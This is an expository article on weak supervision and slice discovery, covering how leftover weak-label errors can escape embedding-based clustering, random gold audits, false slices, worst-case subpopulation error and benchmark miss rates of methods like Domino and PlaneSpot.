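# Weak-supervisor errors that form no cluster in an embedding

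## Weak labels, slices and the errors outside them

Most machine-learning models learn a task from labeled examples, and labels from people who reliably know the answer are expensive. Developers often use a cheaper source that makes more mistakes, called a *weak supervisor*. It can be a small model, a crowd of paid annotators or a set of hand-written rules. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) also includes language models acting as judges and human domain experts. The labels from a weak supervisor are *weak labels*, and the more capable model that learns from them is the *strong student*.

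Much of this vocabulary comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using small language models in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model, or student, was consistently more accurate than its supervisor. According to the theory as Li and Cai summarize it, this happens because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Students trained on correct labels were more accurate still, which is a reason to look for wrong weak labels and correct them.

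Repair requires some trusted labels, called *gold labels*. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise taking them from experts or objective criteria, under well-defined guidelines, and warn that even then some will be wrong. Gold labels are expensive, so usually only a small sample of the data has them. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, where the weak supervisor is a model that reads medical images, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether to use its labels at all that needs only 10 to 50 gold labels.

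Let w(x) be the weak label of an item x, and y(x) its true label, which a gold label provides. The error indicator e(x) is 1 if w(x) differs from y(x) and 0 otherwise. The average of e over a group of items is the group's error rate. Explaining why weak labels are wrong means finding what e depends on.

Methods that try to answer this usually start from an *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input. Similar inputs should get similar numbers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the weak supervisor's answer is right from the numbers in the supervisor's last layer at the end of that answer. Such a network, trained on gold-labeled items to predict where the weak label is wrong, is an *error predictor*. It scores items one at a time, whereas slice discovery looks for groups of bad labels.

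### How slice discovery works

Wrong answers often share a cause. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal lies further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that the way from Ulaanbaatar to Paris leads south. Both mistakes fit a tendency to assume that colder places are further north. If that is the cause, questions that compare cold places with milder ones form a *slice*, a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the labels are wrong unusually often. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such groups.

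A formal version comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. Their system, also named Domino, looks for the mistakes of a trained classifier. A weak supervisor is a classifier too, so the definition carries over once the weak label takes the place of the classifier's prediction. For each candidate slice, a variable S equals 1 if an item belongs to it and 0 if not. The classifier h shows degraded performance on the slice if

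E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε,

where X is the input, Y the true label, ℓ a score such as accuracy, and ε a margin that the user picks. With accuracy as the score, this is a condition on the error indicator:

P(e = 1 | S = 1) > P(e = 1 | S = 0) + ε.

The error rate inside the slice must exceed the rate outside it by more than the margin, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at 10 percentage points for the classifiers they trained. They also require the slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept an expert in the field would recognize. They give several reasons why bad labels bunch in this way, including ambiguous classes (annotators may disagree on whether a hot dog is a sandwich), labeling rules that respond only to images from one type of scanner, and annotators who label street signs from a country they do not know.

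The search and the repair that follows it take five steps, the first of which is embedding. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which represents a picture and a phrase describing it by similar numbers.

Then comes clustering, with information about errors added. Plain clustering would group similar inputs whether or not their labels are right. One could attach each item's loss to its embedding as one more number, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers drown it out. They fit a mixture model instead. Each cluster j has a region of the embedding space (a normal distribution), a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predicted labels. The fit maximizes

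Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of item i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the predicted one, here the weak label. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count against the embedding. A high γ tends to produce clusters full of mistakes whose members may have little else in common, and a low γ produces clusters of similar inputs that may contain few mistakes. Domino's default is 10.

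The third step ranks the clusters by error. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the mix of predicted labels differs most from the mix of true labels. This difference is only a proxy for the error rate, because opposite errors can cancel out. If a cluster is half positive and half negative and the supervisor mislabels 40% of each class, both mixes are fifty-fifty and the difference is zero. Domino reduces this risk by starting each cluster from a single type of outcome, such as false positives.

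Someone then has to inspect the top clusters and work out what their members share. Domino helps by retrieving the phrase whose embedding best matches the cluster. In Zhang and colleagues' variant, an annotator confirms item by item whether a mistake belongs to the pattern. This is also the time to measure each cluster's error rate, on gold-labeled items that weren't used to form it. A cluster built with error information contains many errors by construction, so its error rate on the items used to build it is too high. Domino also uses an item's true label to decide its membership. Most weakly labeled items have no true label, so their membership has to be decided from the embedding and the weak label alone.

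The last step is to correct the labels. If they are yes or no, inverting every label in a slice where 60% are wrong lowers the error rate to 40%. Inverting would raise the error rate in a slice where only 40% are wrong, so the options there are to buy gold labels, give the items less weight in training, or drop them.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, automate the correction for cases with several weak supervisors. Their method, Liger, divides the embedding space into clusters and estimates each supervisor's accuracy in each cluster from agreement between supervisors, without gold labels. Votes and true labels are coded as +1 or −1, and aᵢ is the average of supervisor i's vote times the true label, so 1 means always right and −1 always wrong. If the supervisors err independently within the cluster, the average product of two supervisors' votes equals aᵢ · aⱼ.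 Three supervisors give three such products, enough to solve for the absolute value of each a. Liger also extends supervisors' votes to nearby items they skipped. With both techniques, it beat ordinary weak supervision by 14.1 points across six text and video benchmarks. The theory behind it assumes smoothness, meaning that items with similar embeddings have similar chances of a wrong vote.

### What "no coherent slice" means

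After a team has corrected every slice it found, some weak labels outside those slices will normally still be wrong. These are the *leftover errors*. If another search finds nothing, the team may conclude that the leftover errors form no coherent slice, but people can easily take that phrase to mean more than it does.

Let φ be the embedding and G the family of groups that the clustering method can form from φ(x). The errors form no coherent slice, relative to φ and G, if no group g in G of reasonable size satisfies

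P(e = 1 | g) > P(e = 1 | not g) + ε.

This means that no group that can be formed with this embedding and this clustering method has an error rate clearly above average. Both qualifications are needed because, if any set of items counted as a group, the set of all wrong labels would be one, with an error rate of 100%, and every collection of errors would form a slice. Restricting which groups count makes the statement informative, but also makes it relative to the chosen embedding and clustering method.

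The family can be too coarse. Dividing 100,000 items into 25 clusters puts an average of 4,000 in each. A pocket of 100 items that are all wrong raises the error rate of a cluster that size by at most 2.5 percentage points, well within a margin of 10 points. The clustering can therefore miss the pocket even if the embedding separates it perfectly. A finer search on the same embedding would help.

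Searching an embedding more finely doesn't help if the embedding lacks the relevant property. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on slice discovery in object detection and related tasks, most existing methods implicitly treat slices either as partitions of a representation space or as combinations of predefined attributes. Both approaches limit in advance what can count as a slice, and a different space or set of attributes can give different slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026), whose clustering is similar to Domino's, uses a space of named concepts that the model predicts before its final answer. It groups items whose concepts the model gets wrong in the same way. Mistakes that are close together in that space can be far apart in a general-purpose image embedding.

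How well such searches work in practice, and how often they miss errors with a common cause, are empirical questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give users "a false sense of security" about slices it did not recover.

### Chance errors, hidden attributes and planted errors

Fang and colleagues divide annotation errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and don't bias the labels in any particular direction. Systematic errors recur predictably, as when a model misjudges certain topics or does worse on certain writing styles.

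The errors of real weak supervisors are systematic to a considerable extent. Burns and colleagues call the errors of their small models "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions, the error predictor of Uzunoğlu and colleagues ranked a randomly drawn correct answer above a randomly drawn wrong one 92% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been purely random. However, that result covers all of the model's errors, and those left after a slice search could be much less predictable.

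Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the errors of a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change, are fixed functions of the input, so two X-rays with the same ambiguous shadow get the same wrong label. Taken literally, this means a deterministic supervisor makes no random errors, because the complete input always determines the outcome. It is more useful to define a *chance error* as an error that no property of the input predicts, where a property must be general enough to carry over from the items on which someone noticed it to new ones. The identity of a single item does not qualify. Under this definition, an annotator's slip of the mouse is a chance error, and so is a deterministic model's mistake if nothing short of the full input would have predicted it.

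A *hidden attribute* is a property that affects the supervisor's errors but that the embedding used for the search does not record. The earlier labeling rule, for example, responds only to images from one type of scanner. An embedding that records the scanner type will group the rule's failures together. If the embedding records anatomy but not scanner type, the same failures scatter over all the clusters and look like chance errors within each one.

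An embedding can record a distinction more or less strongly. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover known groups of online comments from a language model's internal representations. With a few hundred annotations, they recovered groups defined by identity, such as comments concerning women or Christians, with high accuracy. For groups defined by a reaction, such as "disagree" or "sad", accuracy did not improve much with fewer than 1,000 annotations. They attribute the difference to the fact that comments in the identity groups share vocabulary, unlike those in the reaction groups.

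A *planted error* is a wrong label placed by someone who wants to do harm or avoid detection. Diochnos (2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory. Under noise, a random process selects which items can be corrupted, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them. In a poisoning attack, the adversary chooses which items to corrupt, within a budget of changes.

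Diochnos also sorts label noise into three classes that resemble the kinds of error just described: noise independent of the input and its true label, noise that depends on features or structure but is otherwise random, and adversarial noise. The match is imperfect, because errors in a found slice and errors from a hidden attribute both belong to the feature-dependent class. The theory doesn't include an embedding, so it doesn't distinguish attributes that are hidden from the embedding from those that aren't. Planted errors also overlap with the other kinds because they are defined by who introduced them. For example, a saboteur who chooses targets at random produces errors with the same statistics as chance errors.

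### A running example

In this invented example, a weak supervisor labels 100,000 items yes or no and gets 12,000 wrong. A slice search finds two slices.

| Group | Items | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 |
| Slice B | 6,000 | 40% | 2,400 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 8% | 7,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 12% | 12,000 |

The two slices hold a tenth of the items and 4,800 of the errors, or 40%. The other 7,200 are leftover errors. Every cluster among the remaining 90,000 items has an error rate of 8%, so there is no third slice to correct. This example assumes the rates are known exactly, but a real team would have to estimate them from its gold labels.

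At least three different worlds would produce this table.

In the chance world, each of the 90,000 items is wrong with probability 0.08, independently of the other items and of the input. A cluster of 3,000 items contains about 240 wrong labels, scattered at random within it. Eyuboglu and colleagues used this pattern in some of their test cases, simulating classifiers with a high error rate inside a known slice and random errors outside it, so that there would probably be no other slice to find.

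In the hidden-attribute world, 9,000 of the 90,000 items share a property that the embedding does not record. The supervisor mislabels 7,200 of these (80%) and none of the other 81,000. The group is spread evenly over the clusters, so a cluster of 3,000 items has 300 members of the group. Of those, 240 have wrong labels, which again gives the cluster an error rate of 8%.

In the planted world, a person chose the 7,200 items and corrupted their labels. To reach 8% in every cluster, the person must have spread the changes in proportion to cluster size. Someone who expected a slice search and had access to a similar embedding would do this.

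If an expert would recognize the property that the hidden group shares, the group meets Domino's definition of a slice by a wider margin than either slice the search found. Its error rate is 80%, against about 5% for the other 91,000 items, a gap of 75 percentage points. The gap is 50 points for slice A and 30 for slice B. The definition does not mention an embedding, but the search depends on one, and here it misses the worst slice in the data. If somebody identified the property, inverting the group's 9,000 labels would cut the leftover errors from 7,200 to 1,800. No comparable repair exists in the chance world, because there is no property to identify.

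Some standard theory also excludes an error rate of 80%. Massart noise, a common model of feature-dependent noise, lets the chance of a wrong label vary from input to input but keeps it below one half everywhere. Diochnos notes that labels from a previously trained model can break such a limit on parts of the data, since the model may be systematically biased there.

The hidden group would mislead Liger too. Smoothness fails because items with nearly the same embedding can have a chance of error of either 0 or 0.8. Suppose three supervisors are each wrong on 80% of the hidden group, independently within it, and never wrong elsewhere in the cluster. Each has a true a of 0.84, or 8% error. Because all their errors fall in the same tenth of the items, they agree more often than independent supervisors would. The average product of two votes is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.936, whereas independence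 across the cluster would give 0.84², or about 0.71. The estimate of a is therefore the square root of 0.936, about 0.97, which gives an estimated error rate of 1.6%. In the chance world, where supervisors err independently, the same calculation gives the correct 8%.

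## Measuring how much error the found slices leave

A team can estimate error rates like those in the running example with a *random gold audit*. The team draws items at random from the whole dataset, buys gold labels for them and counts how often the weak label is wrong.

### The audit and its interval

The procedure takes four steps:

1. Fix the slices, with a written rule that assigns any item to one of them or to none.
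2. Draw a simple random sample from all the data, so that every item has the same chance of selection, including items in clusters that look clean.
3. Buy gold labels for the sample and estimate the total error.
4. Subtract the errors that lie inside the slices and report the rest with an interval.

Suppose the team buys 1,000 gold labels. On average, 100 of the items will fall in the two slices, and 48 of those will have wrong weak labels. The other 900 will contain about 72 errors. If the team gets exactly these counts, it will find 120 errors, a rate of 12%, which corresponds to 12,000 wrong weak labels in the full dataset. The slices account for 4,800 of them, which leaves 7,200 elsewhere.

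The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For the leftover errors, p is 0.08 and n is 900, which gives 8% plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. The 90,000 items outside the slices therefore contain between about 5,600 and 8,800 wrong labels.

The slices hold 48 of the 120 errors, or 40%. The same formula gives an interval of 31% to 49%, which is wider than the sample of 1,000 items suggests because the estimate rests on only the 120 wrong labels. The 40% also overstates how much of the error the slices explain. At the background rate of 8%, the 10,000 items in the slices would have had about 800 wrong labels anyway. Only the other 4,000, a third of all the errors, come from whatever makes the slices worse than the rest.

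### Why the audit must cover regions that look clean

A team could use its gold labels only in the slices, where errors are concentrated. Splitting 1,000 labels evenly between slices A and B would narrow the interval for slice A from about 15 points either side to about 4, but the team would get the same results whether the other 90,000 items contained no wrong labels or 50,000. Selecting items at random from the whole set would cover those items and make it harder for a saboteur to keep planted errors out of the audit.

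In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) measured how much error can go undetected in such a region, using a dataset of 12,726 products. Each label states whether a product's text supports a given attribute, such as its color. A panel of 21 language-model judges (seven models with three prompts each) voted on every label. The majority agreed with the label for 88.9% of products, and those labels were accepted without human review. If all of them are counted as correct, the original labels were 92.6% accurate. An expert then checked a random 400 of the agreement cases and rejected 12. After weighting, the estimated error rate in the agreement region was 2.37%, which means the region contained more than a fifth of all the wrong labels. Including these errors lowered the accuracy of the original labels to 90.5%.

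Automatic error detection cannot replace the audit. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in a popular collection of scanned documents. About 10.5% were wrong. Larson and Leach then tried confident learning, a method that looks for labels that conflict with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. In the test portion, where 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, the method estimated an error rate of only 2% to 6%, depending on the model. It flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and it found the fewest with the most accurate model. Larson and Leach attribute this to the models learning the errors, which were frequent and consistent. For example, many pages labeled as letters were memos.

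Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, on document searches in lawsuits. One side reviews a random sample of the documents that its search missed or its reviewers judged irrelevant. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the plaintiff was ordered to run one. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate how much of the relevant material the search found, and advises sampling the reviewed documents too. The same applies to slices, because the share of error they explain depends on the number of errors both inside and outside them.

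A team can collect extra gold labels in some regions if it samples every region at a known rate and weights the results by the regions' sizes. In the running example, the weighted total is 0.04 × 60% + 0.06 × 40% + 0.90 × 8% = 12%. Gold labels that happen to be available can't replace such a sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels harmful content and errs more often on risky or widely viewed items. A convenience sample would misstate that model's error rates, so the validation items have to come from the same probability sample as the measurement. A sample drawn this way can also help correct estimates computed from weak labels.

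The labels used to find the slices should not also be used to measure their error rates, because they overstate those rates. Suppose that slices A and B have error rates of 70% and 50% on the search data, but their true rates are 60% and 40%. The team would attribute 5,800 of the 12,000 errors, or 48%, to the slices. It would conclude that 6,200 errors remain, when the true number is 7,200.

### When the sample contains no errors

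The interval formula fails if the sample has no errors, because it gives a width of zero. The *rule of three* then gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, where n is the number of randomly sampled items. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 900 items sampled outside the slices had been correct, the upper limit there would still have been about 0.33%, or 300 wrong labels.

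In the SynthAVE audit, all 21 judges had agreed on 100 of the 400 products, and the expert rejected none of those 100 labels. By the rule of three, up to 3% of unanimous labels could still be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues put the accuracy of their final labels between 96.7% and 99.0%, but that interval includes only the uncertainty from split votes and assumes that unanimous labels have no errors. A 3% error rate among unanimous labels would add about 1.1 percentage points of error to the whole dataset.

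These intervals also assume that the gold labels are right. When a second expert relabeled the same 400 products, there were 5 rejections instead of 12. In an earlier study of the scanned documents, Larson and colleagues estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 16,000, with a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The full review of the same portion of the data found 9.0%. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review an entire category see more borderline cases, and that some errors show up only across many documents.

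### False slices

A team might also search the audit sample for another slice. Suppose it divides the 900 gold items outside the known slices into 50 clusters of 18, and the true error rate is 8% in every cluster, so there is no slice to find. Each cluster then has about a 5% chance of containing four or more errors, and two or three of the 50 will probably do so. Four errors in 18 items is a rate of 22%, against less than 8% for the rest of the sample. This gap exceeds the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to define a slice. About 11 other clusters will contain no errors, even though their true error rate is also 8%.

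This is the multiple-comparisons problem. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) notes that eight tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For the 50 clusters here, the chance is over 90%. The paper's tool, Slice Finder, accepts a slice only if its extra loss is large and statistically significant. It limits false discoveries with α-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. The user doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance, which suits an open-ended search.

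Fairness research offers other safeguards. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected proportion of groups that an audit flags falsely. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) to compute bounds that hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. Auditors can also use these bounds to certify that a group's performance is adequate.

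Such corrections make real slices harder to detect. The simplest one divides the 5% by the number of tests. A cluster in the example would then need seven errors among its 18 items, and a cluster with a true error rate of 30% would reach seven only 28% of the time.

Checking the suspect clusters on fresh labels is usually a better use of money. The team could buy 100 new gold labels in each of the three worst clusters and decide beforehand to accept a cluster only if those labels reveal 15 or more errors. A cluster with a true error rate of 8% would pass about 1% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 22% would pass about 97% of the time. The team would also make only three comparisons instead of 50. *SubROC* (2025) automates this split between searching and testing. It searches one part of the data, then compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class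 balance from the other part, and corrects for the number of candidates.

An apparent pattern can be much weaker on fresh data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for properties of questions that were associated with errors by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In one analysis of a long-document benchmark, one property out of 34 stood out, and the error rate was 36 points lower among questions that had it. On held-out questions, the gap was 5 points. They also shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. With 41 candidate properties, the search still selected at least one in 23% of trials, and the held-out check reduced this to 8.5%.

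Failing the check is weak evidence against a pattern when samples are small. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the size of their own, which had 115 to 160 questions, and confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for them to confirm it 80% of the time. Passing the check doesn't prove that the property a group's members share causes their high error rate, so *GH-ESD* also tests whether errors become more likely as items fit the group's description more closely.

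### How bad an undiscovered group could be

Even if the team finds no further slice, the audit gives an upper limit on the error rate of any undiscovered group, because a group can't contain more errors than the whole dataset. If the overall error rate is r, a group containing a share a of the items has an error rate of at most r/a, or 100% if r/a is larger than 1. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that for a deterministic model, the worst group of share a has exactly this error rate.

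For the 90,000 items outside the slices, the limits are as follows. The last column uses the upper end of the audit's interval.

| Share of the remainder | Items | Highest possible error rate if r = 8% | If r = 9.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 40% | 49% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 80% | 98% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 100% | 100% |

A tenth of the remainder could thus be 80% wrong, as it is in the hidden-attribute world of the running example. But the limit is just as high in the chance world, where the worst tenth is only a collection of unlucky items. A tighter limit requires deciding which groups count.

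### Worst-case subpopulation performance

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the user make that decision by choosing a set of attributes Z, such as the source, date and length of a document. Their measure is the average loss in the worst group that Z can define, among groups that make up at least a share α of the data. With the error indicator e as the loss, let μ(Z) = E[e | Z] be the error rate among items with the same attribute values. The measure is

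W_α = sup E_Q[μ(Z)],

where sup means the largest value over all allowed groups. A group is a distribution Q of the attributes, and it is allowed if the whole population P can be written as P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α. In other words, the group has weight a and the rest of the population, Q′, has weight 1 − a.

Nobody has to list the groups in advance, and combinations of attributes are included automatically. A model's error can be much higher for a combination than any single attribute suggests. Li and colleagues found that the error of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone.

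Searching all possible groups directly would be impractical, but the problem has an equivalent *dual* form with a single unknown number η:

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] },

where (u)₊ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the cutoff that separates the share α of the data with the highest μ(Z) from the rest. Adding the average excess over the cutoff to the cutoff itself gives the average error rate of that worst share. Finance uses the same quantity, under the name conditional value-at-risk, for the average loss in the worst cases.

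The result depends heavily on Z. In the hidden-attribute world, 10% of the 90,000 remaining items have an error rate of 80% and the others have none. If Z includes the hidden attribute and α is 0.2, the cutoff is η = 0 and the formula gives (1/0.2) × 0.1 × 0.8 = 40%. The worst fifth consists of the hidden group and an equal number of correctly labeled items. If Z is only the embedding, μ(Z) is 8% for every item, so the worst-case error is also 8% for any α. If Z includes the full input and the true label, μ(Z) is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic supervisor, which gives the limit r/a again.

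| Attributes in Z | Worst 20% | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Embedding and hidden attribute | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Full input and true label | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Li and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, in which the user sets the highest acceptable loss and the method finds the smallest group size α\* at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the team tolerates an error rate of 20%, α\* is 0.4 when Z includes the hidden attribute, so only groups with at least 40% of the remaining items are sure to meet that limit. When Z contains only the embedding, groups of every size meet it.

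W_α depends on μ(Z), but a gold label gives only e for one item. Li and colleagues therefore split the gold sample into parts and train a model on all but one of them to predict errors from Z. On the part they set aside, they average the predictions for the share α of items with the highest predicted error rates, then add the average of actual minus predicted error for the same items. They repeat this with each part set aside in turn and average the results. The estimate is in effect the observed error rate of the items predicted to be worst. If the model predicts errors poorly, these are not the worst items, and the estimate will tend to be too low.

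Small groups require many samples to assess. With 900 gold items and α = 0.1, the average over the worst tenth depends on about 90 items. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that estimating such an average can require about 1/α times as many samples as estimating an overall mean to the same precision, which is ten times as many here.

With well-chosen attributes, the measure can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of satellite images, all about 60% accurate on photographs taken up to 2013. When Z consisted of metadata such as location and cloud cover, a model based on CLIP had a much better worst case than the other three. It was also the most accurate on photographs from 2016 to 2018, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. For images from Africa, the figures were 38% against 31% to 33%. Adding the true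 label to Z made the worst case considerably worse.

A team can only include attributes that somebody recorded. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) evaluates a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care and has a guarantee on its overall risk. The dataset does not identify the manufacturer, hospital or patient, so groups could be compared only by which sensor signals were present. In the 6% of evaluations without a usable pulse signal, the risk was 2.6 times as high as in those with complete signals (16 of 213 against 180 of 6,133), even though the system met its overall guarantee. If one manufacturer's monitors have a similar problem, nobody could detect it from this dataset.

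## How often slice discovery misses errors with a common cause

An audit shows how many errors remain but not whether they share a cause. If a further search for slices finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often such searches miss existing slices. Researchers can't measure this miss rate on ordinary datasets, because nobody has a complete list of their slices. They instead train classifiers to fail on groups they choose and count how many of those groups a search recovers.

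### Slices built into synthetic images

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built a test of this kind, SpotCheck, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They generated pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trained classifiers to tell whether a picture contained a square. In each of 100 configurations, six to eight features varied, such as the color of the circle or the texture of the background. Each classifier had one to three slices, which the paper calls blindspots, and each slice was a combination of five to seven features. One slice might be pictures with a striped square of a certain color and some text on a speckled background.

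The slices were created by giving every training picture inside them the wrong label and every other training picture the right one. The classifiers were then right about 99% of the time outside the slices and almost never inside them.

The study that introduced PlaneSpot ran it and three other methods on correctly labeled test pictures. Domino clusters CLIP embeddings together with labels and predictions. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss in the classifier's internal representation, and Barlow fits a decision tree to features from another image model. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's representation of each picture to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the results.

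Each method could return ten groups. A group belonged to a slice if at least 80% of the group's pictures came from that slice. A slice counted as found if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of its pictures. The *discovery rate* is the share of slices found, averaged over configurations. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no slice.

| Method | SpotCheck discovery rate | SpotCheck false discovery rate | COCO discovery rate | OpenImages discovery rate |
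|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Even PlaneSpot missed about one slice in eight under favorable conditions. There were almost no errors outside the slices to obscure the pattern, whereas the weak supervisor in the running example is wrong on 8% of the items outside its slices. Plumb and colleagues also tuned each method on 20 further configurations whose slices they knew, but a team searching its own data has no known slices to tune on. Spotlight found between 48% and 88% of the slices in the tuning set, depending on a single parameter.

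### Photographs, and what an empty search is worth

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. With real photographs, mislabeling a group during training doesn't always make a classifier fail on it, so they kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the classifier missed clearly more objects inside every intended slice than outside it. They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, but the discovery rates still fell to between 0.09 and 0.48.

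Part of the drop may come from unintended slices. A classifier trained on photographs probably has weaknesses besides the intended ones, and if some of a method's ten groups capture those, they don't count as successes. On OpenImages, another photograph collection, each slice was a single kind of bird and a method had to cover only 30% of it. The rates were 0.39 to 0.61.

These rates indicate how far an empty search should change a team's mind. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that one more slice exists, and that its search never reports a slice that isn't there. If the search finds 88% of slices, an empty result lowers the chance to

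(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5) ≈ 11%.

If it finds 48%, the chance falls only to 34%. At 9% it barely moves, from 50% to 48%.

The COCO rates could also be too optimistic for weak supervision. Those searches used a test set of 44,584 photographs with trusted labels, while a team with a weak supervisor may have only a few hundred such labels.

### Which slices the methods missed

All four methods found a smaller share of a classifier's slices when it had more of them, on both synthetic pictures and photographs. Earlier evaluations, including the original one of Domino, mostly used classifiers with a single slice, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. Narrower slices were also harder to find. In SpotCheck, every method except Spotlight did worse as the number of features defining a slice rose from five to seven, and on photographs all four did worse on slices such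 as "elephants with people" than on slices such as "zebras".

Every method was also less likely to find a slice whose definition included relative position, meaning whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from an outside model, were more sensitive to the choice of features than the two methods that use the classifier's own representation. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues replaced its CLIP embedding with the classifier's representation.

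That improvement requires a weak supervisor with its own representation, such as a small model. A classifier that has learned to mislabel certain squares must somehow distinguish them from the others, so its representation probably records the difference. A crowd or a set of rules has no such representation, so the team has to use an outside embedding, which may not record whatever caused the errors.

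In many misses, the method merged pictures from several slices into one group. Among the slices that PlaneSpot missed, 57% of the pictures were in such groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other three methods. Plumb and colleagues then looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map for the ten configurations with the most merging. In eight of them, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the embedding had separated them and the clustering had merged them.

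When slice discovery merges errors with two or three different causes into one group, the group has a high error rate but no single description. Someone who inspects it may well conclude that the errors are unrelated. A high-error group that nobody can describe is therefore worth splitting and inspecting again before the team gives up on it.

### Whether people read the groups correctly

A search is useful only if someone can work out what the members of a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study in which 15 computer science students tried to do this for groups of COCO photographs. The model had ordinary training, so its errors arose naturally. Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and wrote down what kind of photograph the model handled badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino,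 PlaneSpot, or random samples of the model's errors.

The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those photographs than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. For the random errors, 35% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

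How well a description fitted its group had no detectable association with whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods' focus on errors, which can lead them to pick out the mistakes within a group on which the model does well overall. If a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a cluster of photographs from the 10% it gets wrong would still look coherent.

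The students also often disagreed with each other. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and all different for 30%.

A person's impression of whether the leftover errors have anything in common is weak evidence either way. It is better to write down several candidate descriptions, including ones that fit only half the group, and measure the error rate on new items that match each description.

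### Three reasons for a miss

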